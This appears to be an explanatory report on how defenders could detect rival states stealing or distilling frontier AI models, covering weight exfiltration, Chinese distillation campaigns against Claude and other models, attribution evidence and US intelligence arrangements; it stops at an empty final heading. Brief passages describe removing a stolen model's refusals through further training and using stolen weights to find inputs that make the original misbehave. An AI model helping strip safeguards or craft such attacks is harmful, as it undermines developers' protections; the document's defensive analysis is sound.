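# Intelligence on how rival states use stolen or illicitly acquired AI models

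## What is a defender trying to find out about a stolen AI model?

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, over months and at great expense, until it gives useful answers. Running the finished model to get those answers is called inference. Anyone who has the file can run the model without the company that made it, so governments and AI companies worry that a rival state or company will copy the weights of a frontier model, one that is among the most capable at the time.

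The victim of a model theft may not notice it, because copying a file leaves the original in place. A defender who suspects a theft therefore has to work out from indirect signs whether a rival has the model and what the rival is doing with it.

### Why the weights are worth stealing

The usual starting point is a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, which interviewed 32 experts about protecting weights and defined five security levels. RAND's case for concentrating on the weights was mostly about cost. Producing the weights reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Getting output from a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so GPT-4's training bill would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The figures are old, but the imbalance is what attracts a thief, since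 nearly all the expense comes before the weights exist.

A thief also needs enough chips for inference and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take out of the building.

Paying customers use a model on the developer's servers, without access to its weights, so the developer can log exchanges, refuse requests, or close accounts. A rival with its own copy runs the model on its own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. The copy retains some safeguards, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can remove them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip the safeguards and share the unrestricted model with others.

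### Theft, distillation and false accounts

People often use "stealing a model" for two practices other than stealing its weights. In distillation, a rival puts many questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers. The new model has different weights and only some of the original's capability. A rival can also use the original on the developer's servers, through false accounts or a reseller. "Illicit acquisition" covers both practices as well as weight theft, and much public argument fails to distinguish the three. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the NSA, CISA and the FBI had accused Chinese companies of extracting American capabilities through distillation.

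The difference matters because distillation and false accounts normally run through the developer's own servers, where they leave logs and the developer can shut them off. In April 2026, for example, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key for querying Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody had reached the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have shut off their access to the model.

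The routes also affect one another. According to the same commentary, Anthropic expects stricter customer checks and defences against distillation to make stealing weights comparatively more attractive. A thief can also distil a stolen model, with no limit on queries and no one monitoring them. A rival model that resembles an American one might therefore derive from answers bought through false accounts or from a stolen copy, and the resemblance alone is not enough to tell which.

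### Four questions that need different evidence

"Has the rival got our model?" combines several questions, and a source that answers one may not help answer another.

- **Does the rival hold the weights?** Much of the evidence here lies at the scene of the theft. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and Anthropic, in its risk report of February 2026, lists limits on the rate at which data can leave its sensitive systems as one of its main controls. The arithmetic is simple: two terabytes take about 44 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, and more than 18 days at a tenth of that speed. A long transfer gives a defender time to notice. But a record of data leaving does not show who ended up with it, or whether the file arrived complete and unencrypted.

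- **Can the rival run them?** This depends on chips, on engineers, and on software that fits the architecture. A major state can surely find enough of each for a small group of users. Serving millions of people is another matter, and so is running thousands of copies at once. A spy agency might also hold a file for months before anyone with suitable machines gets to use it.

- **Has the rival altered them?** It may have trained the refusals away, added its own documents, or shrunk the model to run on weaker hardware. A defender who assumes the copy behaves like the original could then badly misjudge it, and the changes may also make the copy harder to recognise. To find out, someone needs the suspect model, its outputs, or a person who worked on it.

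- **What does the rival use them for?** This is what a defence ministry most wants to know, and it is usually the hardest to learn. A model that drafts reports for a procurement office and one that hunts for flaws in a power company's software may be the same file on the same racks.

A defender who establishes that a rival is running a stolen copy, and not reaching the developer's own service through a false account, also knows that the rival has the file and is able to run it. But proof that the rival has the file doesn't show whether the rival is using it.

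Four kinds of intelligence bear on these questions. Signals intelligence comes from intercepted communications and access to a target's computer networks, and could catch the transfer itself or officials discussing it. Human intelligence comes from people with access, including recruited sources, defectors and whistleblowers, who can explain a purpose that no measurement reveals. Technical intelligence here means measuring things such as the size and power supply of a data centre or a suspect model's answers. A provenance test compares those answers statistically with the original model's. Open-source intelligence draws on published or commercially available material such as research papers, procurement notices and job advertisements. It is cheap and probably best at showing whether a rival could run a large model at all.

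### What a thief would want, and what it would leave behind

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column in The Cipher Brief, lists the motives usually attributed to China for stealing such models. The column appeared just after the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek, but its list still applies.

The most direct motive for stealing a model is to run it for military and cyber work. The column notes that the Chinese military already uses American models whose weights are public, so it would presumably use stolen ones. Cyber operations leave traces in the victims' networks, where investigators can study the malicious code and the pace of the attack. Those traces are ambiguous, since an attacker with a good model of its own, or with a false account, could leave much the same ones. Planning and intelligence analysis leave even less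 evidence because they happen on closed networks, and outsiders would learn of them only through an intercept or a human source.

A rival might instead want to use the model to speed up its own AI research. The column's author thinks the most valuable targets for this are unreleased models that developers use internally, some of them built to automate research. A sign of this use would be a laboratory advancing faster than its chips and staff seem to allow. This is weak evidence, because laboratories also advance quickly when they have good ideas, and outsiders seldom know how many chips a laboratory has.

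Studying the file takes the fewest people and machines. Engineers could learn the model's architecture from it, though the file doesn't contain the training data or training code. They could also use the weights to find inputs that make the original model misbehave, then try those inputs on the version the defender's companies and agencies rely on. A small team could do this almost undetected, though unusually effective attacks on the original or familiar design choices in the rival's later models might reveal it.

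Training the rival's own models on the stolen model's answers is the motive most likely to leave public evidence. The column describes how a company could transfer a stolen model's capabilities into smaller, cheaper models and undercut the American developers. The company has to let customers use those models to make money from them, so the original developer can query them too.

A state has little reason to offer the stolen model itself to the public, and one that wants a lasting advantage would keep quiet about it. Serving the model at scale would tie up chips to compete with a developer that could cut its prices or release something better. It would also give the developer a way to recognise its own model. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on the sabotage of AI systems, observes that the risk of attribution constrains states, because a state caught attacking American companies suffers diplomatically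 and may face retaliation. Once alerted, the developer would also tighten its security before the next model was ready to steal. Criminals or activists might publish a stolen model anyway, and a company under commercial pressure might sell a disguised model derived from one.

Stolen AI models are harder to see in use than older kinds of stolen technology. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk on security, describes how China stole many of the designs for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost over $50 billion, and built a similar aircraft. The speaker could show a photograph of the two side by side, since aircraft have to fly where people can see them. A model can do its most valuable work in a building that looks like any other data centre, so the uses that matter most to a defender are also the least likely to become public.

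### Has a state done it?

As of early December 2026, no government or developer has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by anyone up to December 2025, and no confirmed case has followed. RAND counted one leak of a leading model, Meta's in 2023, and arguably a second, of a model by the French company Mistral, reported in early 2024. Both leaks became public knowledge immediately, which one would not expect of a theft by a state.

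Rival states very likely have the means to steal a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 in which two people familiar with security reviews placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's security scale. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, but stopping states takes level 4 or 5. Anthropic objected that the reviewers had no access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the story. There is still little left to dispute on the main point, because Anthropic had already said in its February report that its protections do not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company.

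The lack of a confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model offers some reassurance, because thefts of AI secrets do come to light. In 2024, for example, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing them. But prosecutors can arrest an employee who lives in their country far more easily than they can expose a foreign intelligence service. The public record would look much the same if no state had stolen a frontier model, if a state had stolen one unnoticed, or if a government knew of a theft but kept it secret to protect its source.

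### Why look for thefts as well as prevent them

If a defender cannot rule out theft, some of its effort may do more good if it goes toward discovering a theft and limiting the harm than toward further security measures. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that planning for the aftermath of a theft was important, but left it outside the scope of its report.

A rough calculation shows when intelligence is a better purchase than prevention. Suppose a theft would do a harm of size H, and a sum of money could lower the probability of theft by five percentage points. Spending it on prevention then saves 0.05H. Suppose the same sum, spent on intelligence, would raise the chance of discovering a theft in time from 20 to 50 per cent, and a timely discovery would let the defender avoid 40 per cent of the harm. If the probability of theft is 30 per cent, intelligence saves 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.036H, which is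 less than prevention saves. If it is 50 per cent, intelligence saves 0.06H, which is more. These numbers are invented, but in real cases too, intelligence gains value as theft becomes more likely, and it has almost no value, however likely the theft, if the defender could do nothing with the information.

A sceptic should question that last condition, because nobody can recall a copied file. As a general rule for prioritising threats, Anthropic's February report says that the harder a threat is to spot early and respond to, the more sense it makes to concentrate on prevention. A well-hidden state theft seems to fit that description closely. The reply is that a stolen model does much of its damage over months of use, and during that time a defender can still repair the software under attack, revise its estimate of the rival's strength, or guard the next model better. The value of knowing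 how a rival uses a stolen model depends on how much those steps would help, which varies with the model and the rival.

What a defender needs to find out also depends on how quickly a stolen model becomes outdated. *AI Security Priorities* says that theft could erase years of technological advantage. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage estimates that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, and adds that companies have much besides weights to protect and are right to consider the cost of security. If he is right about the lead, a defender who takes a year to discover a theft is mostly learning about an outdated model, at least where the worry is economic or military competition. If the worry is that someone will use the model to help build a biological weapon, the copy stays dangerous after better models appear.

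A column in The Cipher Brief recommends that American intelligence agencies identify state efforts against AI developers and warn the companies quickly. That would help against an attempted theft. Once a stolen copy is in a rival's data centre, the agencies need sources among the people who run the model, possibly for as long as it is worth running.

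## What is publicly known about rivals acquiring and using American models illicitly?

Nearly all the public evidence of illicit acquisition concerns distillation by Chinese companies, and most of it came out in 2026. Two American developers made accusations in February. The White House took them up in April and July, and in September three security agencies published a list of six companies. These accounts give much more detail about who collected answers from American models than about what the companies did with those answers.

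### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

On 12 February OpenAI released a memo it had written for the House of Representatives' committee on China. *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, presents the memo as an allegation of theft. OpenAI's wording was more careful. According to Defense One (2026), it said it had seen evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models", which does not establish that DeepSeek had finished a model trained on ChatGPT's answers. Yusuf Mahmood was less cautious when he testified to the same committee in April. He cited the memo and said that Chinese companies use distillation attacks to create near-frontier models without costly innovation.

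Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, gives a fuller account. It describes campaigns by three Chinese companies that together collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, by far the most famous of the three, accounted for about 150,000, or less than 1 per cent.

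Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts open at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day, and the six-week total is larger than the total Anthropic had counted for the other three companies together.

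Many of the prompts in the February cases asked for output that is mainly useful for training a model. DeepSeek's accounts had Claude grade answers against a rubric. Such grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. The accounts also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step, which produces training data for a model learning to reason. Other prompts asked for politically safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted these to teach its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

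### How Anthropic traced the accounts

Anthropic had to work out that thousands of accounts were connected before it could identify who was behind them. The main clue was repetition. Many customers send harmless-looking prompts that tell Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but ordinary customers don't send tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times.

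Anthropic attributed each campaign by comparing the accounts' IP addresses, the metadata attached to their requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies confirmed seeing the same actors on their own services. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap.

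Anthropic says it attributed each campaign with high confidence. That confidence seems justified if the matches are as good as it describes, since a link to a named researcher is hard to explain any other way. But Anthropic described the evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the matches. The totals are probably less reliable than the attributions, because at least one reseller mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and Anthropic had to judge which were which.

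### The White House memo and the accusation against Moonshot

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, sent the heads of government departments a memorandum called NSTM-4. According to Asia Times, he wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models, using tens of thousands of proxy accounts. He named no companies. The main addition to what Anthropic had already posted was the government's claim to have information of its own, which may well have come from the developers.

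Kratsios also conceded in the memo that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". According to ASIS International's summary of the memo, they let foreign companies sell much cheaper products that seem to match the originals on certain benchmarks. A defender who relies on test scores could therefore overestimate a distilled model, which may match Claude on a published benchmark but be much worse at the work a ministry or an army wants done.

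In mid-July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) that anyone can download. A week later, Kratsios accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. AI researchers disagreed over whether Moonshot would have had time to do so.

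*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who pointed out that Fable 5 was released publicly on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days belonged in the Guinness book of records. Nobody could train a model of that size from scratch in two weeks, so the dates rule out any claim that K3 was trained from scratch on Fable 5's answers alone.

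This argument is weaker against the narrower claim that Moonshot added answers from Fable 5 late in the second stage of training. Companies first train a model on a vast amount of text and then, in this much shorter second stage, on examples of good answers and on practice tasks. Moonshot may also have had more time than Xian assumed. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, restrictions on Fable 5 began on 12 June, so some people were already using the model before then. An outsider can't tell from the release dates whether Moonshot was among them, but if it was, through a reseller or otherwise, it had at least a month.

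### The joint advisory of September 2026

The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory (AA26-251A) that the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published on 8 September 2026. The agencies accuse six companies of extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, and argue that distillation is the core of how these companies develop models. The table lists the allegations by company.

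| Company | Period | American models named | What the answers were allegedly for |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1; Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews; GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Mini, GPT-4 Nano, GPT-5; Grok 4 | R1 and V3: reasoning, legal tasks, writing, agent functions |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4, 4.5 and 4.5 Thinking, Opus 4.1, Fable 5; GPT-3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-5, GPT-5 Codex, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-oss-20b; Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Image, Nano Banana; Grok Code Fast-1 | Kimi K2 and K3: software engineering, mathematics |
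| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude-4, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet; GPT-5 | Qwen models: software engineering, customer service, image and character creation |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4, Opus; Gemini 1, 2.5 Pro, 3 Pro | M2: reasoning, software engineering |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.1, and the 4.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku; GPT-5.2, 5.1, 5.1 Codex, 5 Pro and 5 Mini | Step 4: coding, agent functions |
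| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5; Claude Opus | Z.AI's own models |

The advisory is vague about volumes. It gives a total for all six companies and says Z.AI obtained billions of tokens of GPT-5.5 data, but Anthropic's counts are still more precise.

The lists of models are specific, but some of the entries or some of the advisory's dates must be wrong. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, but at least eight of the twelve models it supposedly distilled for them came out later, beginning with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. The agencies may mean later versions of V3 and R1, since DeepSeek kept updating both during 2025. Even then, the agencies say the campaign ended in "mid-2025", and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out between August and September.

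Moonshot's list has smaller oddities. "Nano Banana" is a nickname for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image, which the agencies list separately, and OpenAI gives away the weights of GPT-oss-20b, so nobody needs a false account to use it. These oddities don't make the central accusation false, but they suggest that the lists were assembled without much checking, so a finding about a particular pair of models shouldn't rest on them.

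In the advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training costs misleading, because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which gives it as the cost of the final training run only, excluding earlier research and experiments. The agencies may be right that American models supplied some of the data. But only answers that DeepSeek had collected by December 2024 could have made the original V3 cheaper, which rules out every model on the list except the older GPT ones.

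The agencies said the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this means awareness, not direction, and that the agencies qualified even awareness with "likely". CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* goes further and reports that political leaders in Beijing tacitly encourage the practice. Awareness alone would show little, since officials in Beijing could have read Anthropic's accusation in the news by the end of February. The distinction matters to defenders because a company that distils a model to sell a cheaper one is a different problem from a state that orders the work and decides where the result goes.

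Much of the information in the advisory, such as the use of cloud providers and resellers to hide who is asking, could come from developers' logs. The agencies also describe software that automatically switches to another route when a developer blocks one, and systems that evaluate the quality of the answers to detect countermeasures. These details are harder to get from logs. Some of the skills they list for DeepSeek, such as "API rule-driven tasks" and "Writing using CoT drafts", look like dataset names. The agencies may have had information from inside the companies, or they may have inferred the systems from traffic across several developers. They don't say which in the entries on individual companies.

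### Were the answers used in training?

A developer's logs show the questions an account sent and the answers it received, and metadata can link the account to a company. Neither shows what the company did with the answers. It may have used them to train a model, to test a different one, or not at all, because its engineers found them no better than what they already had.

Staff at Chinese laboratories also use Claude for ordinary work. NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. This may breach Anthropic's terms, but it doesn't involve training a model on Claude's answers. So showing that an account belongs to a senior researcher at a Chinese laboratory doesn't prove distillation. The content of the prompts is stronger evidence, because it is hard to think of an everyday reason to have Claude reconstruct the reasoning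 behind thousands of finished answers.

The MiniMax campaign comes closest to connecting collected answers with a particular model. Anthropic detected it while it was active, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could follow it through to the launch. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that only wanted a good programming assistant might also switch to a better one, but would be unlikely to do so as fast or at such volume. Together with the prompts and the match to the roadmap, this makes training by far the most likely purpose. How much the answers improved the finished model is still unknown.

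The public evidence against Moonshot is weaker. The agencies state as fact that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3, but the advisory's entry on the company doesn't explain how they know. They may have good evidence that they can't publish. Without it, the public has only an official assertion, a motive and a tight timetable.

In November, a different kind of evidence came from people who said they knew the companies' plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but did not. One unnamed person attributed the delay partly to increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, summarises Reuters' finding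 that Moonshot had begun to distil Google and Meta models as OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

If this is right, the delay is better evidence than any log that Z.AI used the answers, because a company whose schedule slips when the answers stop was presumably training on them. But the claim about Z.AI's safeguards rests on a single anonymous source, and flagship models run late for many reasons. New American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres also took effect on 19 November, and the same source expected them to delay the launch further. Being cut off has not stopped Z.AI from making progress. It has meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times as large.

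### China's reply, and how much distillation explains

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. These denials are weak evidence, because a government would issue them whether or not the accusation was true. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. Their silence is weak evidence too, because the sanctions already under discussion in Congress could make even an innocent company reluctant to comment.

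A more substantial defence is that distillation is common practice. Anthropic agrees that the method is legitimate and widely used, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones for customers, and the agencies accept that it is a useful research technique. Shen reports that several of the experts who objected to the Moonshot accusation pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, and called the accusations "political" and "reckless". American developers are also poorly placed to complain because, as CyberScoop observes, they face lawsuits from artists, authors and media organisations who say the companies trained on their work without permission.

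These are fair objections to the word "theft". But a defender still needs to find out whether a rival distilled a model and how much capability the rival gained, whether or not that broke a law or a contract. The campaigns Anthropic describes differ from common practice in using thousands of fraudulent accounts to get round a ban on access, and none of these objections contradicts that.

The main disagreement is about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The agencies infer from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the critical core of the companies' work. Anthropic says the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Kyle Chan, who researches Chinese technology policy, was more sceptical, arguing in testimony to the House China committee in April that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress.

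Chan seems to be right, at least on the public evidence. The scale of a campaign shows how much a company wanted the answers but doesn't measure how much it gained from them. The quantities also look modest beside the rest of a model's training. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so even ten billion tokens of answers would be less than a thousandth of that. Good examples matter far more than their volume suggests in the last stage of training, where a model learns to reason and use tools, and those are the skills the companies sought. But a company still needs its own engineers and chips to build the large model that learns from the examples. Anthropic itself notes that distillation at scale requires advanced chips.

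Anthropic also has an interest in the answer. It has long supported export controls on chips, and it argues that people who don't know about distillation wrongly take rapid Chinese progress as a sign that the controls have failed. That may be true, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, and a defender who accepts it too readily will underrate what Chinese laboratories could do if all American developers cut off their access.

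The disclosures contain very little information about what the Chinese state does with the resulting models. Anthropic warns that foreign laboratories can feed distilled capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems, but it reports no case of this in its post.

### What the record says about stolen weights

None of these accusations involves copying an American model's weights. Kratsios spoke in July of "stealing proprietary US technology", and Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, of a "heist", but both were talking about answers that a model had given. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) discusses the April memo alongside the case of a former Google engineer charged in 2024, who allegedly shared trade secrets with two Chinese companies. That case concerned theft in the ordinary sense, but the secrets were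 about the hardware and software of Google's AI data centres.

The companies' behaviour suggests, if anything, that they had no stolen copy of Claude or GPT. A company that can run Claude on its own machines has little need to pay a reseller for thousands of accounts and replace them as Anthropic shuts them down. MiniMax's rush to the new model would be hard to explain if it already had a copy of that model. Moonshot's reported turn to Google and Meta would also be hard to explain if it had a stolen copy. The inference is fairly strong for these companies over the periods the evidence covers.

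The public evidence reveals much less about the Chinese state. An intelligence service that had stolen a model's weights would have good reason to keep them from commercial laboratories, whose staff change jobs. Without access to the weights, the six companies would have kept distilling as before. Most of the detailed evidence comes from developers' logs, which would not record any use of a stolen copy.

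## Who collects this intelligence and how does it reach AI developers?

American spy agencies don't have enough people to look for everything they need to find, so the president sets intelligence priorities. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI), who oversees the country's 18 intelligence agencies, turns these priorities into a ranking called the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. The agencies use it to decide whose communications to intercept and whom to recruit. The ranking is secret, but presidential orders give some idea of where stolen AI models might stand in it.

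### The presidential orders

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, says in Section 3.2 that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain and repurpose" the results of American AI work. President Biden issued it in October 2024 and gave the National Security Council staff and the DNI's office 90 days to review the President's Intelligence Priorities and the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. They were also to recommend changes that would help agencies identify and assess foreign intelligence threats to the AI industry and related ones such as chip-making.

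Bloomberg Government's *White House Tasks US Intel Agencies With Hunting Down AI Theft* (2024) reported that the White House's AI memorandum made competitors' operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority. But Section 3.2 of the memorandum orders only a review and recommendations within 90 days. That deadline passed on 22 January 2025, two days after Biden left office, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone acted on the review.

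In June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the new memorandum criticizes NSM-25 for imposing ideological mandates and encouraging dependence on single vendors. Neither criticism concerns section 3.2, so Trump probably did not want to abolish the AI industry's protection from spies. If the review did add a priority to the framework, that priority may have survived, because the framework is a separate document.

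Biden's review was about spying on American companies. Trump's wording in NSPM-11 is closer to the question of how a rival uses a stolen model. In section 4(e), he tells the DNI to prioritise collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies, and of foreign "AI applications and uses", that threaten American security or competitiveness. That would clearly include a foreign army running a stolen American model, but it would also include much else, from foreign chips to foreign AI regulation. The number of analysts who work on stolen models depends on later decisions that are secret.

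DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported that the FBI and the DNI's office must build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies. In the memorandum, that phrase describes partnerships for getting the newest models to government staff. Section 4(c) covers protecting the companies, and gave the DNI, the NSA and two departments 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, helping to vet staff, and defending against distillation.

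On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that DNI Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it. It will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026). It sounds like a general AI policy body, and there is no sign that it replaces NSPM-11 or has new orders to collect intelligence. It may still help a little, because the official responsible for collection priorities now has a reason to talk to AI companies regularly.

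### Who holds which piece

Responsibility for the subject is spread across several agencies, and much of the evidence belongs to private companies.

| Who | What it can learn | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| NSA | What rivals write, say and store, from intercepts and access to foreign networks | The unpublished details that would identify a particular model |
| CIA | What a model is for and who ordered its use, from recruited people abroad | Sources among the few engineers who work with the model |
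| FBI | Who inside the United States helped, from interviews, searches and court orders | Any view of a data centre abroad |
| Commerce Department's model evaluators | How well a rival's released model performs and how it behaves | Access to models on closed networks |
| The developer | Its own logs, and how a suspect model compares with its own, including unreleased ones | The identity of whoever is behind a foreign server |

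The NSA deals with AI companies through its Artificial Intelligence Security Center. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute used to have a clearer claim to that role, because NSM-25 made it the government's primary contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since published tests of Chinese models. But Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Commerce Secretary, and the partnerships it orders run through the NSA.

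### A case that neither side could settle alone

Suppose the NSA intercepts a message in which an engineer at a Chinese military institute complains that "the American model" takes up 1.9 terabytes, has 94 layers (the successive stages of calculation inside a model) and won't fit on his servers. The message alone doesn't prove that the model was stolen. American companies publish the weights of some models, so he may have downloaded one legally, or he may mean a Chinese model distilled from an American one. Even if the NSA checks his figures against published models and finds no match, it can't tell which model he has or whether it was stolen, because developers keep the layer counts of their best models secret.

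Suppose also that an American developer discovers that 700 gigabytes were sent from one of its systems to a rented server in Singapore over three weekends. The transfer could be a theft or a badly configured backup. The company can't find out who rented the server. It has an unreleased model with 94 layers and a size of 1.9 terabytes, but no particular reason to connect that model with a transfer less than half as large.

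If the two shared what they knew, they would see that the size and layer count matched, and the NSA might know that Chinese hackers had used the same server before. They would then have strong evidence that the institute held the weights, and the developer would know to look for the missing 1.2 terabytes. They still wouldn't know what the institute wanted the model for. A CIA source might be able to tell them, and might even bring out some of the model's answers. Only the developer, or someone it trusted with the unreleased original, could test whether those answers came from a copy.

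Either the NSA or the company has to disclose something first. If the NSA gives the company the two figures and they leak, the institute can work out whose message the Americans read. If the NSA leaves them out and warns only that a foreign state may have one of the company's models, the company has almost nothing to check. If the company goes first, it has to admit a possible breach and reveal trade secrets about its architecture.

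Developers could instead give the NSA descriptions of their unreleased models in advance, so that the agency could look for matches without revealing an intercept. But this would give spies another place to steal the descriptions from. If a company has an employee with a security clearance, it would be simpler to let that employee read the whole message in a secure room.

### The warnings to Congress

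Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that the government was not well prepared for this kind of work. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, as saying that counterintelligence (finding and stopping foreign spies) "has lagged way behind". He blamed the shift of resources to counterterrorism after the September 2001 attacks. Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that frontier AI companies are now an obvious target for China's Ministry of State Security. Defense One adds that the White House has created a dedicated counterintelligence framework for quantum technology but none for AI.

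In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, testimony to the same committee, Feith argues that no private company can match the capabilities and intelligence of the states that attack AI laboratories. He wants lasting channels for sharing classified threat information and government help with vetting staff. He says Washington has no systematic way of noticing when a company becomes important enough for China to target. Often it finds out because the company wins a defence contract or suffers an intrusion.

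This last problem applies to OpenAI's and Anthropic's suppliers, but hardly to the two companies themselves, which every intelligence service has heard of. The contractors who got a key to Anthropic's models in April worked for data-labelling firms, which few counterintelligence officers would have had any reason to watch.

These witnesses no longer run the agencies they criticise and may not know about every secret programme. But the Senate Intelligence Committee, which oversees those programmes, reached a similar view. In its *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the committee said it had "repeatedly heard" of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI companies about counterintelligence risks.

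### What the law requires, and what Congress is still considering

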